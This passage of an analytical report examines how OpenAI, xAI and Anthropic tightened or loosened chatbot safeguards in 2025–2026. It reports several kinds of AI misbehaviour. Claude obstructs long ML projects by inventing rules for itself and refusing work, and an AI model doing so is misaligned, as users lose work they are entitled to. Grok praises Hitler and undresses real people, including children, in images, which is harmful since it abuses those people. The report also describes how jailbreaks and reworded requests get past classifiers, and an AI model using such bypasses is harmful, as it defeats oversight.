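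Age prediction also failed the researchers' checks. They registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. Its replies acknowledged the stated age, but over many days the accounts never moved to the teen version. OpenAI's system looks at how people use ChatGPT over time, and testers working through a list of prompts may not look like ordinary teenagers, but a stated age of 13 is about as clear a signal as a user can give.

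OpenAI told Engadget that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards worked in practice. Common Sense Media has interests on both sides, because the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that did the testing, and Common Sense Media sponsored a California law on the subject. The law, named after Adam Raine, covers crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reported that the governor signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's endorsement, and that it takes effect in July 2027. OpenAI will then have to provide some of these protections whatever it had planned, so part of what it does before that date may be preparation for the law.

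A week after the report, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, sued OpenAI over his suicide in April 2026. They allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI sends alerts only to parents who have linked their accounts, so a court may need to know whether the Habibs had linked theirs and whether OpenAI had given them enough reason to.

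### The measures of 30 October 2026

OpenAI set out its policy on violence in April 2026. Its models were supposed to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. They could still discuss violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, as long as they left out operational detail. The company admitted in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that the line between harmless and harmful uses could be subtle.

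On 30 October OpenAI tightened its limits for teenagers. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems that people could misuse, even when a question looked harmless and the account showed no sign of violent intent. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* noted that teenagers could still ask how to prevent or calm a violent situation and where to find support.

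OpenAI wrote that its limits on discussing past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking". ChatGPT will give less detail about the attacks and the attackers, even if the detail is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

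ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such conversations, OpenAI may pause the account, and it is working on alerts to tell parents when this happens to a teenager. OpenAI said the safeguards would start to appear over the following weeks.

OpenAI's limit on weapons information was a shift from relying on signs of intent to restricting a subject. Intent is hard to judge, particularly from a single question, but restricting a subject affects many more innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teenagers ask a million practical questions about weapons and security systems, and 100 come from people planning harm. If a classifier already catches half of those by looking for signs of intent, restricting all the questions stops 50 more and blocks about 20,000 harmless questions for each one.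 OpenAI is deliberately accepting a large number of false positives, which may be reasonable given how much damage one attack can do and how rarely teenagers need ChatGPT for this information.

The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 is the obvious incident to connect with these measures. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police, because it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for referral. Engadget reports that Altman later apologised publicly for not alerting the police.

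Tumbler Ridge explains OpenAI's April policy better than it explains the decision to give teenagers less information about weapons. OpenAI had noticed alarming conversations but told nobody who could act on them, and restricting information about weapons would not have alerted the Canadian police. The April policy describes the criteria for contacting the police as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin, though one quarter's figure does not show whether the company had become more willing to make them.

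The October measures also match Common Sense Media's findings only partly. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA listed those findings in its summary of the measures, but the alerts that failed in Common Sense Media's test concerned suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. An alert about an account paused for violent conversations would not have reached any of the parents in that test. OpenAI also says it has strengthened age prediction, which now keeps checking for new signals, and this change is closer to what the researchers had criticised.

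### Gradual protection, legal defence or settings held back

OpenAI says it protected teenagers step by step as its tools improved. The Polish technology site CHIP.pl argued in November 2026 that the company was mainly protecting itself against claims that its chatbot had told people things it shouldn't. The technology columnist Mike Elgan argues that OpenAI could have used stricter settings all along.

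| Step | What OpenAI had announced | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, late September 2025 | Described on 16 September | Raine lawsuit in August |
| Age prediction, January 2026 | Described on 16 September 2025 | Raine lawsuit, and the 42 attorneys general |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | In July, a general promise of more protection | Florida's lawsuit in June |
| Limits on weapons and past attacks, 30 October 2026 | In July, a general promise of better safeguards against serious harm | Common Sense Media's report on 7 October, eight state lawsuits on 14 October |

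Age prediction is the most convincing example of gradual protection. OpenAI described the tool and its intended use, then introduced it four months later. But OpenAI announced the plan almost three years after releasing ChatGPT and three weeks after the Raines sued, so it was a planned response to a problem that was already public rather than planned staged deployment.

OpenAI also did not need age prediction to protect teenagers who gave their real age. ChatGPT asked Common Sense Media's testers for their age when they opened an account, and a company can apply stricter rules to anyone who gives an age under 18. Age prediction helps only with users who lie about their age or don't give it. It also doesn't explain the new limits on describing past attacks, because those apply to all users.

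The timing is some evidence of legal self-defence. OpenAI announced the October measures 16 days after eight states sued it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse ChatGPT of promoting violence, assisting with it or failing to discourage it, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August. OpenAI already faced lawsuits over a man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let one of these lawsuits proceed alongside a similar case in a state court. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

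OpenAI faced so many lawsuits and official demands during this period that almost anything it did would have come soon after one of them. Sixteen days is also a short time to write new rules, consult experts and retrain safeguards. Anthropic needed several weeks just to rewrite one classifier. So OpenAI had probably begun the work before the states sued, although it may have announced the measures before they were ready, since it said they would arrive over the following weeks.

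The states' main charge, that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not, further complicates the legal explanation. Each safeguard OpenAI advertises to parents gives the states another claim to test, and failing to send a promised alert may hurt the company more in court than never promising one. A cautious lawyer might have recommended the limits on weapons information but would have had doubts about launching ChatGPT for Teens. Torney described the launch to Engadget as a "marketing exercise", which fits the teen version better than legal caution does.

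*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) calls the teen version an admission of guilt. Elgan argues that OpenAI has shown it knows which features make people dependent on ChatGPT and how to turn them off, but leaves them on for adults because dependence is profitable. He points out that by October 2025 OpenAI had published its own definition of unhealthy attachment and an estimate of how many users showed it.

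The technical part of this argument is sound. Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a set of prompts, settings, classifiers and interface features, none of which requires a new model. If the Raines' allegations are true, they would strengthen this part of the argument, because OpenAI's monitoring would have been flagging messages about self-harm months before parents could receive an alert.

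But a company can know how to write a restriction without knowing whether it will help, and the drop in hotline referrals suggests that some of these settings did not work as OpenAI intended. Elgan concedes that the adult version already deflected conversations about suicide and that the teen version was only marginally stricter. Restrictions also have drawbacks for adults, many of whom had complained when OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious in 2025. A later improvement also does not prove that a company was at fault earlier, and American courts generally do not accept one as evidence of negligence, partly because companies would otherwise be afraid to make repairs.

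The parental controls were mainly responsive patching after the Raine case, although the family disputes that the failure was unforeseen. Age prediction was planned, but the plan grew out of that response. The October measures look like a response to growing pressure over violence, and no single event accounts for all of them.

Elgan's argument applies best to a restriction that OpenAI announced ten weeks after he wrote, under which it would describe past attacks in less detail. The company did not need to estimate users' ages or judge their intent to impose that limit, so it could have done so at any time since 2022. In April 2026 it was still defending neutral questions about the history of violence.

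## Grok in 2025 and 2026: published prompts and pressure from regulators

Outsiders had to reconstruct most of ChatGPT's restrictions from announcements and tests. They can look more closely at Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Since May 2025 xAI has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps a dated record of every edit to a file. Those records help to explain why xAI stopped Grok from posting on Musk's social network X in July 2025, after it had praised Hitler. They are less useful for January 2026, when xAI restricted Grok's image tool after people used it to undress strangers in photographs. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, and has since gone by the names SpaceXAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

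### Why xAI published its prompts

xAI began publishing the prompts after two embarrassments. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact, X users discovered that somebody had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Musk. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduces his post, which Babuschkin or X later deleted. In it, Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

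On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI again blamed an unauthorised edit and restored the previous prompt. xAI then published its prompts on GitHub.

Publishing prompts guards against such edits only if the published text is the text in use. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, which Willison thought clearly inadequate. The date of an edit on GitHub is therefore the date it was uploaded, which may not be when Grok started to follow it. This could explain why Fortune (2025), citing the programmer Lucas Hansen, dated the July change to a Monday, while *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* dated it to the evening before.

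### The edits and the posts of July 2025

Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for weeks. When it answered that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). He promised to retrain it and asked X users to contribute "divisive facts" (Ha, *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, 2025).

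The table sets the published edits beside press reports and xAI's own timeline, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes.

| US Eastern time | Published prompt | Grok and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | | Musk says that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July, 7:01 p.m. | xAI tells Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | The press reports Grok's replies about Hollywood's "Jewish executives" on the same day |
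| 8 July, 2 a.m. | No matching edit | A code update brings old instructions back into use, by xAI's later account |
| 8 July, daytime | | Grok calls itself "MechaHitler" and names Hitler as the man to deal with Jewish people |
| 8 July, about 6 p.m. | xAI removes the line on politically incorrect claims that day | xAI suspends Grok's replies on X |
| 12 July | | xAI apologises and names three instructions as the cause |
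| 15 July | xAI tells Grok 4, its new model, to rely on independent analysis rather than Musk's views | xAI explains why Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions |

The log shows that xAI loosened Grok on purpose. The company added the line about political incorrectness two days before the worst posts, in keeping with what Musk had asked for, and this time did not blame a rogue employee for the change. The log also shows that xAI removed the line within about two days, during the scandal and before announcing what had caused the posts.

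Because the prompts are public and dated, other people can also test their effects. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive published prompts. The Decoder reports that by 11 July the edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them, mainly on government and the economy. Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok reversed its answer on political violence, now associating the left with more incidents. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The experiment is good evidence that the edits changed Grok's politics, but it doesn't show that they caused Grok to praise Hitler.

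### What the log left out

xAI says that it found the cause by removing instructions and watching how Grok's behaviour changed. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of neo-Nazis, a chatbot that followed all three would join in.

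The first of these lines resembles the instruction that xAI had published on 6 July, but it is different, and Willison could not find it in the history of the published prompts. xAI said the lines came from outdated code that the update had accidentally restored. Somebody relying on GitHub could not have known about the other line and would naturally have blamed the published one, as NPR did on 9 July.

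The timing partly supports xAI's account. The published line had been on GitHub for about 31 hours when the code update went live. If that line had been enough to cause the posts, they should have been about as common on Monday as on Tuesday, but the reports of the worst ones are from Tuesday. However, the replies about Jewish executives were already in the news on Sunday. The code update can explain why Grok's posts became much worse, but not why it was already posting about the subject.

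Musk gave two explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users certainly goaded it, and xAI's three lines would have made it easier to lead. But in one widely read thread, Grok drew attention to a woman's Jewish-sounding surname before users asked what it meant. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. xAI's apology that day described the fault as independent of the model. Both accounts could be partly right, since a prompt can only draw out what a model has learned to write. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly told NPR that he wasn't surprised, given the unfiltered internet text used to train such models.

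xAI's suspension of Grok was responsive patching. The company stopped all of Grok's text replies on X, which was far more than the problem required, then looked for the cause and restored the service. It had meant to make Grok more provocative, but nobody plans for a chatbot to call itself MechaHitler days before the launch of a new model.

Reports conflict on whether xAI also gave up the looser policy. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the line about political incorrectness in Grok 4's prompt in mid-July, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI had removed it. The two outlets may have looked at different files or at successive edits. If MediaPost is right, xAI had decided within about a week that the line was safe to use after all.

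### Opening and closing the image tool

xAI had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". It later marketed a "spicy mode" for making images and video. In December 2025 it opened image generation and editing to all Grok users, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. People on X could now give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it in a few words to undress them. Some of the people in the photographs were children.

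At the start of January, X's safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This threat put the responsibility on users, who would be punished afterwards, and left Grok itself unchanged.

The first restriction came on 9 January, when X limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Rankin presents the limit as a response to these temporary bans and to other countries' investigations, but it came before either ban. Virginia argues that the limit did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". The limit may have deterred some people, because subscribers are easier to trace than anonymous accounts, but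 subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in images.

A broader limit followed mid-month, when X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X would stop "undressing" images in places where this was illegal. Virginia alleges that X's statements about these changes were false or misleading because people could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, says the company also restricted the separate service at that time. These accounts can both be true if the app's restriction came slightly later, applied only in some countries or did not work well.

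### Whether the limits worked

The best-documented count predates all the limits. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts on X that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of what he examined contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The study shows that sexualised pictures were a large part of the tool's use. The 53% does not measure abuse, because some of the people shown may have asked for the pictures themselves.

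Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. She takes the figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and does not explain how the group reached it. The figure covers the period of the scandal, so it cannot show what changed afterwards.

After the limits took effect, Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people on request, even when the user stated that the person had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. The safeguards therefore failed at least some of the time, but it is unclear how often without the number of attempts and failures, and the limits may still have prevented many such images.

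To measure the effect of each limit, researchers would need to count sexualised images per day before and after it, using the same method. The share of images that were sexualised would be misleading on its own. If Grok made 100,000 pictures of people a day before a limit and 10,000 after it, and half were sexualised in both periods, the number of sexualised pictures would have fallen by 90% with no change in the share. The researchers would also have to test the separate app, because users who could no longer make such pictures on X might have moved there.

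### What the regulators have done

Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later it called X's new measures a welcome development but kept the case open. According to Indonesia Tribune, if Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or a tenth of its global turnover, whichever is higher. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Britain's Information Commissioner has also begun an investigation.

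By mid-October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. It had dropped one part of the case after X fixed a fault that let users see pornography without proving their age. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it will send X a provisional view, and X can reply before the final decision.

Ofcom's influence has gone further than its powers. It said a gap in the law prevented it from investigating how people made illegal images in the separate Grok service. But after talking to the regulator, the company restricted that service, first for images of real people in revealing clothes and later for pornography. The company also stopped its companion chatbots, such as Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom has not published what it asked for in these talks, so it is hard to say whether they amounted to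 an outside order. The US government's later action against Claude Fable 5 was a much clearer case, because it imposed a legal requirement.

The European Commission opened its own case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still open in early December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about it. She reports that X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had fined only two companies under the act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, including X in December 2025 over other matters. A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people came into effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article.

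In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a letter two days later demanding that it stop. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, and both states want the companies to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

### Users, censors and the company's own choices

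The company says that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections. The company is right that users chose the victims and typed the requests, and that making such images of children is a serious crime. Some users also traded prompts designed to get round the limits Grok had.

But most of the early requests seem to have needed no such tricks. People asked for an edit in plain words, and the tool made it. When a product does what its users ask, the company can blame them for making terrible requests, but it can hardly claim that they bypassed its safeguards. Virginia argues that most major developers had designed their tools to prevent sexualised images, so xAI knew that other companies took the danger seriously enough to guard against it.

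Musk said that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. The complaint has some force against Indonesia and Malaysia, which also blocked Grok's ordinary text answers by blocking it altogether, but much less against a rule that stops people from undressing strangers in images. The British case also followed a specific finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child abuse images, that Grok was producing sexualised images of adults and children without consent, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

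According to Rankin, Virginia also uses the published prompts as evidence, quoting instructions that tell Grok to "assume good intent" and state that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that somebody is underage. Whoever wrote the second instruction had thought about requests for sexual content involving young people, and had told Grok not to treat those words as a reason to refuse. If these lines were on GitHub before the December launch, they are evidence that xAI chose a loose limit in advance, but not that it expected people to use the tool on photographs of strangers and children. The two lawsuits rely heavily on press reports, so they add little inside information.

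There is little sign that xAI released the tool with few restrictions to learn where the limits should be, which would have required staff to study the results. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, which would be roughly 28 to 42 million per team member.

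The best evidence that xAI retreated under pressure is that some of its limits varied by location. A company that discovers a harmful fault in its product has reason to repair it everywhere. xAI tied its mid-January limit at least partly to places where the images were illegal, and it restricted pornography and Ani's sexual conversations for users in Britain, where a regulator had been asking about them. The permissive launch was therefore a commercial choice, which xAI narrowed as legal and political pressure grew. The scale of the abuse may still have surprised the company, which would make the paying-user limit partly responsive patching, but surprise doesn't explain why other limits varied by location.

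X's risk assessments could show how much xAI and X foresaw. Ofcom is examining whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). If an assessment from before the launch discussed undressing real people, it would show that X knew of the danger. The absence of any assessment would suggest that nobody had looked. The public may have to wait for Ofcom's decision to find out, because Ofcom responded to a freedom of information request about X's answers by citing an exemption that applies however strong the public interest in disclosure.

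## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: a cautious launch, a government order and later loosening

xAI opened Grok's image tool to everybody and narrowed it once the abuse became public. Anthropic planned the reverse for Claude Fable 5. It launched the model on 9 June 2026 with limits that it considered too strict, and promised to relax them. In the next three weeks it also gave up hiding one of those limits from users, suspended the model because of a government order and added a block that it had not planned. It then loosened the limits in August, September and November.

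### The plan before launch

Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos class of models, which are more capable than its Opus models and unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, but only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that supply critical software. According to its launch announcement for Fable 5 (2026), Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer such abilities to all users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported the same condition.

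Anthropic had not said how it would test whether the safeguards were good enough, and it made that judgement itself in less than three months. Just over a week before the launch, it had also filed confidentially to go public, as Goldman reported, so it had a commercial reason to find the safeguards good enough.

But Anthropic had put a lot of work into the safeguards. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards in a bug bounty, which paid people for the faults they found. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

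On launch day Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to everyone. CSO, a magazine for security managers, reported that Anthropic had announced a week before the launch that it was expanding Mythos access to 150 organisations. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it aimed to reduce false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to send fewer harmless requests to the weaker model over time.

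Anthropic gave no dates for the loosening and no target rate of false positives. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 was similarly vague about what would have stopped the next stage.

Anthropic explained in August that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months. Software that is sold first and fixed later usually has too many bugs, whereas this model refused too many questions. The early release is easier to defend than most because the excess refusals mainly affected customers with legitimate questions, rather than third parties who had never agreed to any risk.

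### How the safety margin works

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. Anthropic estimated from what it called early data that more than 95% of sessions would involve no such fallback, but people with early access may not have asked the same things as the general public.

The frequency of fallbacks also varies widely between users around that average. A novelist might never see one, while a security analyst might see several a day. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO at launch that Fable 5 had handed his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks to Opus 4.8.

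Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To use invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100. A request to tidy up a program scores 10, a request to check it for common security mistakes scores 30, and a request to build a working attack scores 90. Without a margin, the company might block everything above 50. A wide margin could lower that threshold to 20, which would also block the check for common mistakes.

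If a user finds a way of wording requests that halves every score, the attack drops to 45, which would get past a limit of 50 but not a limit of 20. The check for common mistakes drops to 15 and gets past the limit of 20. Anthropic calls this kind of bypass a minor jailbreak, because the request that gets through is within the safety margin and isn't dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

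Because of this design, a true report that somebody has bypassed Fable 5's safeguards isn't necessarily alarming. To judge such a report, outsiders need to know which request got through. This information became important three days after the launch.

### The limit that users could not see

Fable 5's hidden limit on help with developing advanced AI worked by weakening the model's answers rather than using a fallback. According to the system card passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic could do this by modifying the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer the answer, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the limit to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

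The limit drew fierce criticism, even though few people were likely to encounter it. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to have his access to leading models undermined in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, the head of fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would let itself use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limit would hurt people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

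By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the X post in which Anthropic explained why the limit had been invisible. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

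This is technically plausible, since a user who sees a fallback can reword the request until it stops happening. But users could probe the cybersecurity and biology safeguards too, and Anthropic had made those visible. It may just have run out of time for this one. Secrecy also had an advantage that Anthropic did not mention in its apology. A competitor who does not know that an answer is deliberately poor may waste weeks acting on it.

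Making the limit visible may also have made it broader. Flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. If the limit did catch more harmless requests, that change was responsive patching. Anthropic had planned the limit and disclosed it, though obscurely, but does not seem to have expected the reaction.

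Anthropic also revised the system card and noted in its change log that these safeguards no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals.

Users remained suspicious long after the hidden limit ended. In November, they complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Edwin Arbus, who works on product and community communications at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work, and said it had withdrawn the hidden measures on 10 June. He attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude may make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable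 5, the later Opus 5.5 and its own internal work.

Users cannot tell from a disappointing answer whether the company has secretly limited Claude or Claude is following a rule it set for itself. Arbus's advice to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones suggests a test. If he is right, the work should recover after the review, whereas a limit imposed by the company should remain. Anyone with a stalled project could try this on several copies of the same session and compare the results.

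Anthropic has since limited help with AI research in another way. When it trained Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, it held back improvements in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company put performance in those areas roughly level with Opus 5.5. Anthropic set this limit before release and has disclosed it, but users will not see a notice when it affects an answer, because the model never acquired the extra skill.

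### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. A company with such controls could have complied by blocking only foreign nationals.

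The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Bove reported that officials feared hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. The concern arose from the report by Amazon's researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government. It complied, but wrote that recalling commercial models over narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators did so across the industry.

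The statement left out some details that did not help Anthropic's case. It correctly said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but not that the UK institute had made progress towards one. It also did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic described the code on 30 June, when it reported that all eight other models it had tried could produce the same demonstration.

This comparison is good evidence that the examples in the Amazon report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique was, because a technique that produces harmless results in some cases might produce dangerous ones in others. To know whether the technique was dangerous, Anthropic needed to try it on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to that class, but did not describe such a test in its account.

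The government therefore had reason for caution even if Anthropic was right about the examples. Someone had bypassed the safeguards of an exceptionally capable model within three days, and officials could not yet know how widely the method would work. But a temporary limit on cybersecurity requests would also have addressed this fear, while leaving the model available to people drafting contracts or writing software.

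The order may also have been partly political. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests from the administration to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Bove does not date the requests, but they presumably came before the suspension. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This history makes the government's unpublished reasons harder to trust, though it does not show that the security concern was a pretext.

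### The terms of the return

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but he did not say what that work had involved.

Anthropic published a list of commitments on the day the controls ended. It said it would give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. The timing suggests that the commitments helped to end the dispute, although Anthropic did not describe them as conditions of the model's return and had already been working with government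 testers for nearly two years.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false positives in ordinary coding. Anthropic said that in a very small fraction of cases the model might still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The order ended in June, but its effects on some customers lasted longer. Glasswing had international partners before the suspension. When Anthropic released the next version in September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating with the government to reach others.

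According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards used before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, experts in the department that sent the order rated the safeguards that had prompted it highly. They may have reached that view only after the order, and the public has only Anthropic's summary of their assessment.

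### Why Anthropic blocked something it called minor

After the order, Anthropic spent two weeks building a classifier that blocked harmless work more often, even though it had promised to reduce false positives and considered the bypass trivial.

The simplest explanation is that the company blocked the technique to end the suspension of its model. Every day of the suspension cost it sales, and it was preparing to sell shares. Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the share sale, as could the risk that the government would switch off its models again. The company would have had good reason to block the technique even if it thought the technique was harmless.

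Anthropic may also have been more concerned about the finding than it claimed, since it had an obvious interest in calling the cause of an ordered recall minor. More likely, it described the examples accurately but was uncertain about what else the technique might do. It named the models that could reproduce the results, so anyone with the report could check the claim, and Amazon could easily have contradicted a false statement.

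A third possibility is that Anthropic would have fixed the bypass regardless of politics, though perhaps later and with less damage to ordinary coding. It had designed the safety margin to block this kind of request, so the classifier had failed even though the result was harmless.

To distinguish these explanations, outsiders could look at how Anthropic treats similar findings that no government has noticed. It has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report faults, for possible bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a scale to judge how serious each one is. The draft has four criteria:

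- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
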